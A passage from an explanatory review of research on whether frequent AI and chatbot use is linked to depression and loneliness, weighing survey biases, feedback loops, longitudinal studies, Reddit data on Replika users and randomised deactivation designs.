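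If the measure is faulty, heavy internet use in general could still explain part of the link with AI. In the earlier survey, people who used social media for most of the day scored 1.55 points higher on irritability after adjustment, while the unadjusted gap for daily AI use in the January survey was 0.9 points.

David Harley concluded from the zero correlation that AI might be affecting "a whole different set of users" from social media, as he told the Science Media Centre. A faulty measure would undermine that conclusion too. The figures on daily posting could also no longer be used as evidence against random answering, because a measure that captures little of people's real habits might miss random answers as well.

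The fault may not affect the question about AI. Daily AI use varied with age much as it did in Pew's surveys, which sample people at random.

### Who joins a panel

Even if everyone answers honestly, people's choices about whether to join a survey panel can distort the link between AI use and depression. The distortion depends on how likely people with each combination of daily AI use and symptoms are to join. Suppose 1% of people with neither daily AI use nor symptoms join, and 2% of people with only one of the two. If 4% of people with both join, the odds ratio in the panel is the same as in the population. If only 3% of them join, the panel's odds ratio is a quarter too low. If slightly more than 5% of them join, the panel's odds ratio is about 1.29 even when there is no link in the population.

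Nobody knows which of these possibilities is closest to the truth. Selection bias would create or exaggerate a link between AI use and depression if, for instance, lonely people who spend their evenings online were unusually willing to fill in surveys.

### How well the project's samples hold up

Weighting cannot remove false answers, but the project behind the January survey also tries to screen them out. According to the COVID States Project's *survey methodology*, it uses a test to keep out automated programs and excludes anyone who fails one of two simple attention checks. It then looks for signs of unreliable answers, such as very fast responses, the same answer to many questions in a row, or an implausibly large number of occupations or religions.

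Mercer reports that checks for fast or repetitive answers miss most bogus participants, as do many attention checks. Questions about things almost nobody has done are more effective. Before screening, 7% of Pew's participants said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, and removing everyone who failed a question like the one about the space station cut this to 1%. The project's check for people who claim too many occupations or religions is similar and probably catches some of the same people. Screening should therefore leave fewer bogus answers than Pew found in its unscreened sample. But one bogus participant in twenty would be enough to produce the link, and Perlis and colleagues do not report how many people they removed.

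The project has also compared its results with other data. *Evaluating the generalizability of the COVID States survey* (Radford, Green and colleagues, 2022) found that its estimates differed by 1% to 7% from others, including those from a Kaiser Family Foundation poll that used random sampling. The differences were largest in small states with little other data and on questions that were worded differently. *Using Opt-In Non-Probability Surveys to Estimate COVID-19 Infection and Vaccination Rates* (Quintana-Mathe, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) later examined how accurately the project's samples measured those rates.

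Checks like these are better at testing common answers than links between uncommon ones. If 70% of honest participants were vaccinated and one person in twenty answered at random, the survey's vaccination rate would be 69%. That figure would pass almost any comparison with official records, but the same number of random answers could create the whole link between AI use and depression. Pew Research Center warns that bogus participants cause especially large errors on questions about rare attitudes and behaviours.

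Harley viewed the January survey more favourably than Ferguson or Ellis did. He called it well conducted and said it replicated links that researchers had already found for social media, smartphones and video games. Those earlier findings make it less likely that the survey's result was purely an accident of one panel, but most of those studies also relied on people's own reports of their use, so they could share the same errors.

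The surveys of AI use for mental health give some independent support to the link between AI use and depression. The Healthy Minds data did not come from a commercial panel, so bogus panel members cannot explain why distressed students used AI more for their mental health. But these surveys measured a narrower kind of use than the January survey. And how often the Chinese students used AI overall was not linked to their depressive symptoms.

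## The case that both directions operate, or that effects differ between people

Low mood could lead people to use AI, and AI use could then lower their mood further. Jodi Halpern, who co-directs a centre for ethics and science at the University of California, Berkeley, raised this possibility when the January survey came out. "It could be a vicious cycle; we just have no idea," Experience Life quotes her as saying. AI use may also harm some people and help others. Both ideas are plausible, but they also make it easy to avoid choosing between the other explanations.

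### How strong a vicious cycle would be

Suppose each extra point on the PHQ-9 leads a person to use AI on 0.1 more days a week, and each extra day of use raises their score by 0.2 points. A chronic illness then raises their score by one point for good. They use AI on 0.1 more days, which adds 0.02 points. Those 0.02 points lead to another 0.002 days of use, which add 0.0004 points, and so on. The total rise is

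1 / (1 – 0.1 × 0.2) = 1.02 points

If each day of AI use per week adds 0.2 points to a person's PHQ-9 score, and each point adds 0.1 days of use a week, the feedback loop makes a lasting rise in symptoms 2% larger. The size of this increase depends on the product of the two effects, here 0.02. For the loop to make the rise 50% larger, the product would have to be one third. If each day of use still added 0.2 points, each point would then have to add 1.7 days of use a week, so a rise of about four points would turn a non-user into a daily user. If each point still added only 0.1 days, each day of use would have to add 3.3 points, and going from no use to daily use would add 23 points on the 27-point scale.

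A strong loop would also produce a strong correlation between AI use and symptoms. If *p* is the product of the two effects, the correlation must be at least 2√*p* / (1 + *p*). This assumes that each effect is the same size for everyone, that habits and moods have had time to settle, and that the other influences on AI use are unrelated to the other influences on mood.

| Product of the two effects | What a lasting one-point rise becomes | Smallest possible correlation |
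|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.02 points | 0.28 |
| 0.10 | 1.11 points | 0.57 |
| 0.33 | 1.5 points | 0.87 |
| 0.50 | 2 points | 0.94 |

A vicious cycle, in which AI use worsens depression and depression increases AI use, is very unlikely to matter for the average person. The raw correlation between AI use and depressive symptoms in the January survey was about 0.05, or perhaps 0.13 if people reported their AI use as inaccurately as they report other technology use. At 0.13, a cycle could enlarge a rise in symptoms by at most 0.4%. A factor that increased AI use and protected mood, as a high income might, could hide a stronger cycle. But it would have to hide nearly all of a large correlation, and adjusting for income and other traits changed the survey's result very little.

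A feedback loop between AI use and mood could still matter for a few people. If 2 in every 100 people had a loop whose two effects multiplied to one third, and AI use and mood were unrelated in everyone else, the correlation across the whole population could be as low as the 0.05 in the survey.

A loop also requires both effects to occur in the same person. People who turn to a chatbot when they feel low may feel no worse afterwards, while those whose mood AI worsens may use it because their job requires it, regardless of how they feel. A study would then find both effects on average, even though nobody was in a loop. And if AI use relieves low mood, the loop dampens a rise in depression. If each extra point on a depression scale adds 0.1 days of AI use, and each extra day lowers the score by 0.2 points, a one-point rise shrinks to 0.98 points.

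### What data would reveal a loop

To find out whether low mood and AI use each increase the other, researchers would have to measure both repeatedly in the same people. If they do, people should use AI more than they usually do after feeling worse than usual, and feel worse after using it more than usual. If someone talks to a chatbot until two in the morning and feels worse the next day, a daily questionnaire could detect it, but surveys several months apart would detect only effects that lasted.

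Outside events would also help test whether AI use and low mood reinforce each other. In people for whom they do, a long chatbot outage should improve mood, and a course of therapy that improves mood should reduce AI use.

The closest test so far concerns loneliness rather than depression. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four English-speaking countries for a year and asked how often they used chatbots socially, including for company and for advice on life decisions. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later.

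That looks like a loop, but the study measured isolation with a single question. With a broader measure of social connection, Folk and Dunn found only that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is a more stable trait, which a few months of chatbot use would hardly change. That is reasonable, but the evidence that chatbot use increases isolation still rests on one question in an exploratory analysis. Even if both effects are real, each is small, and multiplying them gives a very small feedback effect.

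Other data suggest that AI use can reinforce itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it more intensively at the start used it more for companionship a year later, and those who used it for companionship at the start used it more intensively a year later. However, this loop is between two aspects of AI use and does not include low mood.

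A loop is also hard to test statistically. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (2026) used three waves of data. Students who felt more supported by chatbots were less lonely at the next wave in one comparison, but they also became more socially anxious, and socially anxious students became lonelier. Testing for a loop requires a model that separates each person's usual level from their ups and downs, but the one the researchers tried did not converge (the software could not find a stable solution).

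### An average that hides harm

If effects differ between people, the average can hide harm to some users. Suppose AI use raises the PHQ-9 scores of 10% of users by 5 points and lowers the other users' scores by about 0.56 points. These effects roughly cancel out in the average. But if the 24% of US adults who used chatbots daily in early 2026 reacted this way, about 6 million people would be 5 points worse off.

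Perlis's remark that some users probably get substantially worse is consistent with effects that differ between people. But the average effect would also be zero if AI helped 10% of users a great deal and made the rest slightly worse, or if it had no effect on anyone.

Mixed effects should make users' scores slightly more spread out. In this example, the standard deviation would rise from 6.7 to 6.9 if the effects were unrelated to people's mood beforehand. In the January survey, Perlis and colleagues report standard deviations of 7.2 among daily users and 6.7 among other people. This difference is weak evidence of mixed effects, because the spread usually grows with the average on a scale where many people score near zero. Careless answers would also widen the spread.

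In the emulated trial, Perlis and colleagues looked more directly for differences in effect between people. They found no significant differences, but they could not rule out harm to vulnerable people.

### Age and other differences between people

The January survey found a significant link between AI use and symptoms only at ages 25 to 64. Perlis and colleagues tested whether the link varied with age and with gender, and only the result for age was significant. If the link varied with neither, there would still be about a 10% chance of at least one significant result from two tests.

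Their test also does not show which age groups differ from each other. If scores vary about as much in every age group, then given the number of daily users in each, a gap had to exceed about 1.2 points to be significant at ages 18 to 24, and about 1.3 points at 65 and over. The survey therefore had roughly an even chance of missing a gap among the youngest adults as large as the 1.22-point gap it found at ages 25 to 44.

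Even if the link between daily AI use and depression really does differ by age, the effect of AI may not. Daily use was less common at ages 45 to 64 (9.4%) than at 25 to 44 (14.2%), so the older daily users may have been less typical of their age group. If a larger share of them had taken up AI because of an illness or a lost job, the link would be stronger at that age without AI harming them more.

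Random assignment avoids this problem because it allows researchers to compare the effect between groups. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI for either two weeks or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness more in people who had had an account for longer, but its effect did not depend on how much time they usually spent on AI each day. The researchers suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years. This is possible, but they did not randomly assign how long people had had an account, and long-standing users may differ from newcomers in age, occupation or other ways.

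The effects of AI use may also depend on how many friends a person has. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions. The companions could plausibly harm these people, but one would also expect them to be unhappy already.

### What people use AI for

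The survey of Chinese university students compares the purposes of AI use in the most detail. In *Beyond Frequency*, Cao, Zhai and Zheng asked 3,283 students, most of them in the region of Guangxi, how often they used AI and for which of eight purposes. They measured depressive symptoms on a ten-question scale that runs from 0 to 30, and the students averaged 8.9.

How often students used AI was unrelated to their symptoms, but some of the purposes they used it for were related. The table converts the published coefficients into points on the scale. Each figure is the difference between students who ticked a purpose and otherwise similar students who did not.

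| Purpose | Share of students | Difference in symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 87.0% | 1.3 points fewer |
| Translation | 61.0% | 0.6 points fewer |
| Creative work | 44.4% | 0.5 points fewer |
| Chat or emotional companionship | 19.3% | 0.5 points more |
| Writing assistance | 65.6% | 0.6 points more |
| Programming | 17.4% | 0.7 points more |

These results do not show a simple split between harmful companionship and harmless work. The largest difference is for searching, but since most respondents search with AI, it mainly means that the 13% who don't had more symptoms. They may be students who have lost interest in their studies, or who ticked few boxes to finish the questionnaire sooner.

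The lack of a link with frequency is less surprising given that the question asked only about AI use for study or work, and the January survey found no significant link for those purposes either. Most of the students were also near the top of the frequency scale, with an average of 4.27 out of 5, which leaves little variation to compare.

Cao and colleagues also looked for opposing influences. Students who used AI more frequently said they felt more competent with it and were better at judging its output, and both were associated with fewer symptoms. But they were also more likely to report feeling anxious when they could not use AI, which was associated with more symptoms. These opposing associations nearly cancelled out, and the overall association between AI use and symptoms was not statistically significant.

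Opposing effects might look like this in real data, but the study questioned each student only once. A student who is already depressed and anxious may be more likely to agree with "When I cannot use AI, I feel anxious", however AI has affected them. After the researchers accounted for this anxiety and the two skills, the link between companionship and symptoms was no longer significant.

### Who develops problematic use

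*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, November 2026) examines who goes on to have trouble controlling their AI use. Of the 149 US adults who had completed a five-week experiment in the summer of 2024, 114 answered a follow-up survey a year later. The researchers measured problematic use with ten statements, such as becoming fully absorbed when using AI, which people rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

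At the end of the 2024 experiment, participants had said why they used AI: to escape stress or responsibility, for company, for entertainment, or to get things done. Stronger motivation of any of these kinds predicted more problematic use a year later. People whose overall motivation was one standard deviation higher scored about 0.37 points higher on the five-point scale. The data could not show that one motive was worse than another.

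Suh and colleagues then examined whether motivated people had more problems because they used AI more often or because of what they used it for. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 60% of the link between overall motivation and problems, and frequency of use accounted for 18%. Even among people who had wanted AI for practical tasks, emotional use accounted for most of the link.

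However, the comparison is biased towards emotional use because the problematic-use scale covers turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is close to using it "to manage my feelings". The researchers measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so they cannot tell which came first. They also did not measure problematic use in 2024, when some of the most motivated people may already have had the problem.

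Of nine personal characteristics, only age predicted problematic use, with older people reporting more of it. Having a mental health condition in 2024 did not predict it, nor did loneliness or impulsiveness. This is some evidence against the idea that mainly vulnerable people develop problematic AI use, but Suh and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because the sample was small. People with a mental health condition were also more likely to drop out before the follow-up.

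Problematic use was rare, too, with only seven people scoring above the midpoint of the scale. The share of participants reporting a mental health condition rose from 47% in the first survey in 2024 to 68% at the follow-up, but neither problematic use nor frequency of use was associated with having a condition at the follow-up. Problematic users were lonelier then, although loneliness in 2024 had not predicted problematic use.

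In the original experiment, 89 of the 149 people had been assigned to talk to a chatbot about personal and emotional matters every day for five weeks. A year later, they did not differ significantly from the others in problematic use or loneliness. If these conversations commonly started a self-sustaining loop, some difference should have remained. A weak loop would not be detectable a year later, because its effects fade once the conversations that started it end.

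### What would make this more than a compromise

The claim that AI harms some people and helps others fits any result. If a study finds no average effect, the harm and benefit can be said to have cancelled out, and if it finds a harmful one, the vulnerable people can be said to have outweighed the rest. The claim is useful only if researchers specify who is harmed before they see the data. If they instead compare 20 groups afterwards, they should expect one significant result by chance even if AI affects nobody.

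A large harm is fairly easy to test for once the affected group is identified. If researchers could identify the 10% of users whose depression scores rise by 5 points, a randomised trial in which half the participants gave up AI would need only about 60 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the harm. A trial of ordinary users would need about 600 people to include that many. The obvious candidates for the group are people with few friends who use companion chatbots and people who use AI mainly to manage their feelings.

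A vicious cycle is harder to show than either effect alone, because researchers must show that, in the same people, low mood increases AI use and AI use worsens mood. The people whose AI use rises most when they feel low should also see their mood improve most when they stop using it.

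## What studies that follow people over time found

Researchers who question the same people more than once can try to find out whether frequent AI use or depression came first, which the January survey could not show. Suppose two people both score 7 on the PHQ-9 in June, and only one of them uses AI often. If the frequent user scores 9 in December and the other still scores 7, the gap can't be due to a difference in their June scores. Because the comparison starts from the symptoms people already had, depression that began before June isn't mistaken for an effect of AI use.

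Even when AI use comes before depression, it may not be the cause. Someone whose marriage is failing may start asking a chatbot for advice in June and become depressed in November, when their partner leaves. Their depression score in June would not have predicted this, and the failing marriage explains both the AI use and the depression. Researchers can adjust for such a confounder only if they asked about it.

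### How to imitate a trial with survey data

Target trial emulation can make such comparisons stricter. *Evaluation of steroids for acute COVID in the prevention of long COVID*, a study of children's medical records, describes its two steps. Researchers first write the protocol of the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then imitate each part with existing data. For AI use and depression, the parts correspond roughly as follows.

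| Part of the protocol | Ideal randomised trial | Emulated trial |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | US adults | Adults who answered the baseline survey |
| Exposure | Use AI several times a week or more, or less often | The frequency people reported at baseline |
| Assignment | By lot | People's own choice, followed by a weighted comparison |
| Start of follow-up | The day of assignment | The baseline survey |
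| Outcome | PHQ-9 score at follow-up | PHQ-9 score at follow-up |

A study's eligibility rules determine what question it answers. *Diet quality and depressive symptoms in older adults* emulated a trial of diets among Australians aged 70 and over. Its researchers planned to repeat the analysis without people who had marked depressive symptoms at the start, and again without those on antidepressants. Excluding these people changes the question from whether a diet worsens or improves symptoms to whether it brings them on.

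Researchers have to group people by how much they used AI at the start of follow-up. If they grouped people by use over the following six months, someone who became depressed in the second month and then turned to a chatbot would count as a frequent user whose mood had worsened, even though the depression came first.

Weighting is a substitute for random assignment. Imagine 100 lonely people, of whom 40 use AI often, and 100 people who aren't lonely, of whom 20 do. Two-thirds of the frequent users are lonely, compared with 43% of everyone else. To correct this, researchers count each person in inverse proportion to how likely someone like them was to end up in their group. A lonely person had a 40% chance of being a frequent user, so each lonely frequent user counts 2.5 times. The chance was 20% for people who aren't lonely, so each frequent user among them counts five times. After the same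 calculation for everyone else, half of each group is lonely, as would happen on average with random assignment.

Unlike a lottery, weighting does not balance traits that nobody measured, and it balances measured traits only approximately. In the steroid study, a trait counted as balanced if the two groups differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations. That standard would be too loose for earlier depression in a study of AI use, because 0.2 standard deviations on the PHQ-9 is about 1.3 points, more than the gap in the January survey.

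### The emulated trial of AI use

Perlis and colleagues based their emulated trial on three survey waves that ran between 18 June 2024 and 8 January 2025. Of the 19,099 participants at baseline, 2,862 (15.0%) used generative AI several times a week or more, which the researchers defined as high-frequency use. Only 3,109 people (16.3%) returned for follow-up.

In the main weighted analysis, frequent users' PHQ-9 scores changed slightly more favourably than other people's, by 0.18 points, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval from 0.94 points better to 0.59 points worse, p = 0.65). Analyses using other definitions of the outcome found no significant effect either. The researchers also looked for groups in which the effect was unusually large or small, using generalised causal forests, a machine-learning method that repeatedly divides participants by their characteristics.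 They found no significant differences between groups (p = 0.81).

Perlis and colleagues conclude that earlier cross-sectional findings "may have arisen from confounding", in a passage quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*. They add that the average effect across the population is probably modest, although a very small group could still be substantially affected.

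The result was not statistically significant, but the upper end of its confidence interval, 0.59 points (about 0.09 standard deviations), is below both January gaps, 0.86 and 1.08 points. If frequent AI use raised the average user's score by a full point within a few months, this study should have detected it. The data are also consistent with a smaller harm, such as one the size of the 0.4 points that people gained by leaving Facebook, or with a somewhat larger benefit.

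But the January gaps concerned daily use. The emulated trial's definition of frequent users would include both the 10.3% of January participants who used AI daily and the 8.8% who used it several times a week. If the January gaps were entirely due to harm from AI, and only daily use did harm, the average effect among frequent users would be about 0.52 points, just inside the interval. So the emulated trial makes it less likely that harm explains the whole January gap, but does not rule it out.

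Harm that occurred before the baseline survey is a bigger problem. By June 2024, ChatGPT had been available for a year and a half. Someone who took it up in 2023, went from a depression score of 5 to 8 within two months and stayed there would show no change during the follow-up. In a randomised trial, this person's baseline score would have been 5. Perlis and colleagues classed people by how often they already used AI at baseline, so their result is mostly about whether continued frequent use worsens mood, and less about the effect of starting.

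The follow-up was also short, with less than seven months between the start of the first wave and the end of the last, so a harm that builds up over years would hardly show. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives a small reason to take that possibility seriously, because people with older ChatGPT accounts gained more from giving up AI.

Losing 84% of the participants distorts the comparison only if the reasons for dropping out differ between frequent users and other people. Suppose changes in PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of about 5 points and AI use raises scores by one point. Dropout could then produce the published result only if the half of frequent users with the worst changes in score returned about half as often as the other half, roughly 11% against 21%, while other people showed no such pattern. People who feel worse may well stop answering surveys, but it is not obvious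 why this would be so much more common among frequent users.

Some people will also have changed their habits during the follow-up, which makes the two groups more alike and shrinks any estimated effect. The net change was probably small, because the share of adults who used AI at least several times a week had risen only from 15.0% to 19.1% by the spring of 2025. Errors in people's reports of their own use also tend to shrink the estimate, which is a more serious weakness in a study that finds no link than in one that finds a link.

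The search for vulnerable groups had little statistical power. For a group that made up a tenth of the participants, the margin of error would be about 2.4 points in either direction, so the search could miss a harm of 2 points. The p-value of 0.81 is therefore weak evidence that AI affects everyone alike. HMP Global Learning Network says people with existing psychiatric conditions, social isolation or problematic technology use may still need closer attention.

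Finally, although the paper came out after the January survey, its data are older. They describe the AI products of 2024 and a smaller group of users. Perlis and colleagues write that AI use is unlikely to increase depressive symptoms in most US adults. That is a fair reading for the people and months they studied, as long as "increase" means one large enough to matter to an individual.

### Why finding no effect does not prove the reverse

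The emulated trial did not test whether depression leads to AI use, and ruling out the reverse would not prove that it does. If low mood had led people to AI before June 2024, frequent users would have begun the study with more symptoms, which would then have changed like everyone else's. The same pattern would have appeared if loneliness had caused both the symptoms and the AI use, or if careless participants had ticked high answers to every question, because their scores would on average be just as high the next time.

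The result therefore makes harm less likely and the three other explanations more likely, without favouring any of the three. Perlis and colleagues name one of these, confounding, as the probable source of the earlier findings, but that conclusion needs other evidence.

To test whether depression leads people to use AI more, researchers could compare people who used AI equally often in one wave and see whether those with higher PHQ-9 scores used it more in the next. The same data could be used if the later waves repeated the question about AI.

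### Cross-lagged models and within-person change

Many researchers test both directions at once with a cross-lagged panel model, which consists of two equations:

later mood = *a* × earlier mood + *b* × earlier AI use

later AI use = *c* × earlier AI use + *d* × earlier mood

The coefficient *b* measures whether AI use predicts later mood among people who started with the same mood, and *d* measures whether mood predicts later AI use among people who started with the same use. If only *d* differs from zero, mood seems to come first, and if both do, mood and AI use seem to affect each other.

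However, stable differences between people can produce both coefficients even if AI use and mood don't affect each other. Suppose 60% of the variation in each answer comes from people's usual levels and the rest from temporary changes, and that people with a lower usual mood also tend to use AI more, with a correlation of 0.4 between the usual levels. A cross-lagged model would then give values of about 0.10 for both *b* and *d*, because a single questionnaire measures someone's usual mood imperfectly. Knowing how often a person uses AI adds a little information about their usual mood, which improves the forecast of their mood in December even when their June score is known.

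A random-intercept cross-lagged model deals with this by estimating each person's usual level, which requires at least three waves. It then examines within-person change by testing whether someone who uses AI more than *they* usually do later feels worse than *they* usually do. This rules out links created by stable confounders, such as a lifelong tendency to low mood, but not those created by new ones, such as a job loss between two surveys.

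Separating people's usual levels from their year-to-year changes can change the result, as research on an older question, whether pain and depression worsen each other, shows. Bruns and Fahlbusch (2026), in *Re-examining the pain–depression vicious cycle in knee osteoarthritis*, analysed four yearly surveys of 4,638 people who had arthritis of the knee or were at risk of it. The ordinary cross-lagged model suggested a vicious cycle, with significant coefficients of about 0.08 in both directions. When they separated out people's usual levels of pain and depression, the coefficients fell to 0.019 and 0.009, and neither was significant. People with more pain were usually more depressed, with a correlation of 0.39 between the usual levels, but a worse year than usual for one did not significantly predict a worse year for the other.

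Bruns and Fahlbusch caution that finding little evidence of a cycle from year to year does not show that there is none. Pain might lower mood for a few days without affecting it a year later. Similarly, in research on AI use and depression, an ordinary cross-lagged result isn't enough to show a loop, and a null result from widely spaced surveys doesn't rule out short-term effects.

### Evidence that distress comes first

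Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) ran the earliest study to test both directions, *AI Technology panic*, which applied a cross-lagged model to AI dependence and mental health among adolescents. They submitted the paper in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, so it describes a very early period of use and is now mainly of historical interest.

Its result favours reverse causation. According to the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, anxiety and depression predicted later AI dependence in these Chinese adolescents, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* also describes a one-way, long-term effect of mental health problems on dependence. It attributes part of this effect to motives, since adolescents with more problems were more inclined to use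 AI to escape and to meet social needs.

Dependence is not the same as frequent use. An adolescent can use AI every day for homework without feeling dependent on it, and someone prone to anxiety may feel dependent on many things. The study also used the ordinary kind of model, in which stable differences between people can produce false links. The one-way result doesn't rule this out. Stable differences would normally produce links in both directions, but the false link is stronger towards whichever trait fluctuates more. If 80% of the variation in mood were stable and only 40% of the variation in dependence, the false link from mood to dependence would be three times as strong as the one in the other direction. AI dependence in the first year of ChatGPT was probably much less stable than mood.

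A more recent three-wave study of anxiety in university students, *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, had a result that surprised its researchers. Students who were more dependent on AI were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, and they tended to have less anxiety later as a result. The researchers treat this as evidence against a simple story of harm, but not as proof that dependence protects anyone. One of their explanations is that the dependence scale, which covers insecurity without AI and worry about competition, partly identifies students who are busy with AI-supported coursework and so are not avoiding it.

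### Loneliness over a year and over a semester

Folk and Dunn's study of loneliness is the best test so far of whether people turn to chatbots because they feel bad. It found small links in both directions with one of its two measures. According to Hedrih, 2,149 people completed at least one of four surveys, half of them in the United Kingdom and most of the rest in the United States and Canada. Only 979 completed all four. Each survey asked about the past four months, so the researchers could compare chatbot use in one period with isolation in the next.

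Between 26% and 30% of participants used chatbots socially at any one time. That share did not change significantly over the year, so an increase in social users cannot explain why some people became more isolated.

Folk and Dunn also asked about major events, such as moving house, a breakup or the birth of a child, as a partial check on confounders that arise between surveys. None of the events predicted more chatbot use, though a breakup was followed by weaker feelings of social connection. If people commonly turned to chatbots in distress, chatbot use might be expected to rise after a breakup. But few people go through a breakup in any four months, so the study could easily have missed such a rise.

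The link from loneliness to later chatbot use is somewhat better supported than the reverse, because it appeared with both of the study's measures.

Neither direction necessarily holds for depression. Many lonely people are not depressed, and the study counted only social use of chatbots, whereas the January survey counted any use of AI. Still, if lonely people later use chatbots more, to the point of daily use, loneliness could well be one of the confounders behind the January link.

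*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* covers a shorter period. It surveyed students in China three times, about eight weeks apart, and 1,200 of 1,500 completed all three surveys. All had used an AI chat tool in the three months before the study. The analysis examined how supported they felt by the tool but not how long they used it each day, which averaged 38.5 minutes. The results therefore compare users who felt more supported with users who felt less supported, and can't show how users differ from non-users.

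Feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness between the second and third surveys, but not significantly between the first and second. Among students with plenty of support from friends and family, it predicted clearly less loneliness later, but among those with little, there was no significant link in either direction. One would hope for the opposite pattern if chatbots are to help people who have nobody else, though there was no sign that chatbots made these students lonelier.

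The students also completed the PHQ-9 three times, so the study could have tested whether chatbot support and depression predict each other, but it used the depression scores only as a control. Those scores look unreliable. The average was almost identical in the second and third surveys (12.39 and 12.45), with a similar spread, yet the reported share of students who scored 10 or more rose from 55.0% to 72.9%. Such a large change is very unlikely when the averages and spreads are so similar. The study also recruited whole classes. Because classmates tend to resemble one another and the researcher had no record of who was in which class, the published p-values are probably too small.

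### Well-being among Character.AI users

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again an average of twelve months later. They measured general well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support from others, so a low score does not necessarily mean depression. They report that sustained use of AI companions predicts lower well-being, and that less time with other people mostly explains the link.

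The results are weaker than that suggests. Once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and current use, how intensively people used Character.AI at the start had no significant direct link with their well-being a year later (a coefficient of –0.03, p = 0.51). The significant link was indirect. Intensive users at the start tended to be intensive users a year later, and intensive users a year later had lower well-being *at that time*. The second step compares use and well-being in the same survey, so it has the same problem as the January survey. People who felt worse that month may have used their chatbots more as a result.

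Time spent with other people has the same weakness, because the researchers measured it only in the second survey. Someone who is unhappy may see friends less and talk to a chatbot more, without the chatbot use causing the drop in time with friends. The model also had no path from earlier well-being to later chatbot use, so the study did not test reverse causation. The indirect link is tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations for each standard deviation of earlier use.

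Most of the lost participants were no longer active on the recruitment platform, which is less worrying than if they had quit because of their mood. But people with lower well-being at the start were more likely to come back, and intensive users were less likely to. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, though the correction relies on traits they had measured. They also repeated the analysis without the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots by the second survey and got consistent results.

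### What people wrote before and after they joined Replika forums

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Reddit posts instead of questionnaires for a before-and-after comparison of people who used the companion chatbot Replika. The researchers identified people who had used phrases such as "my Replika" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. After matching, 1,984 of these users remained.

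The researchers matched Replika users with three groups: people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who had posted about neither. They matched on how much people posted, which words they used and how often their earlier posts showed signs of distress. They calculated a difference in differences, which is the change among Replika users minus the change in the comparison group over the same time. This removes any stable difference between the groups and any changes that affected all of Reddit.

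Software trained on posts from forums about depression, loneliness and similar problems estimated how many posts contained signs of each. The table shows how much more the share of such posts rose among Replika users than in each comparison group, in percentage points.

| Signs of | Compared with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini forums | Compared with voice assistant forums | Compared with other Reddit users |
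|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 1.28 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Loneliness | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Anxiety | 0.68 | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.54 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

Nearly all of these differences are significant, and they all point towards more distress. This is the most direct evidence in any of these studies that people get worse after they start using AI, but there are other possible explanations. People may start using Replika because something has just gone wrong. One of the 18 companion users whom Yuan and colleagues interviewed had lost a partner and gave a chatbot a personality like hers. Such grief would show up in someone's posts for months, with or without a chatbot. Matching people on their posts from the previous year does little to account for a loss that happened a week before they started using one.

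Joining a Replika forum may also change the measure. People go there to write about companionship and feelings, and the researchers collected everything a user posted on Reddit. A cheerful message about enjoying a chatbot's company in the evenings uses much of the same vocabulary as a post about loneliness. The software analyzes the language of posts, and its accuracy of about 90% on test posts does not show that it can tell these two apart. It is also uncertain when someone started using a chatbot, because their first forum post may come long after their first conversation with one.

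Replika users who write about "my Replika" are very different from the average daily AI user. People who post in the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini forums are a closer match, and subtracting the table's first column from its last gives a rough estimate of how they changed compared with other Reddit users. By this estimate, signs of depression rose by about 0.4 percentage points more among them, while signs of loneliness and anxiety rose by about 0.1 points less and signs of suicidal thoughts by about 0.8 points less. The Reddit data therefore show no consistent change for the worse among users of general-purpose chatbots.

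## What happened when AI use was assigned or withdrawn at random

Even in studies that follow people over time, the effect of an unmeasured event can look like an effect of AI use. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers assign AI use at random.

Suppose a computer tosses a coin for each of 600 people and tells those who get heads to stop using chatbots. Depressed people are as likely to get heads as cheerful people, so low mood can't explain why one group uses AI less. The same is true of loneliness, illness, a lost job and anything else that nobody thought to measure. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the instruction caused the difference.

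Random assignment protects against confounding only when researchers compare the groups as assigned. People who give up AI when told to may be less attached to it than people who don't, so comparing only those who complied could bring confounding back. Researchers therefore usually compare everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they complied, which is called an intention-to-treat analysis. Noncompliance then dilutes the measured effect: if giving up AI improves a score by 1 point and 80% of the group comply, the average improvement is 0.8 points. Dropout is harder to deal with than noncompliance.

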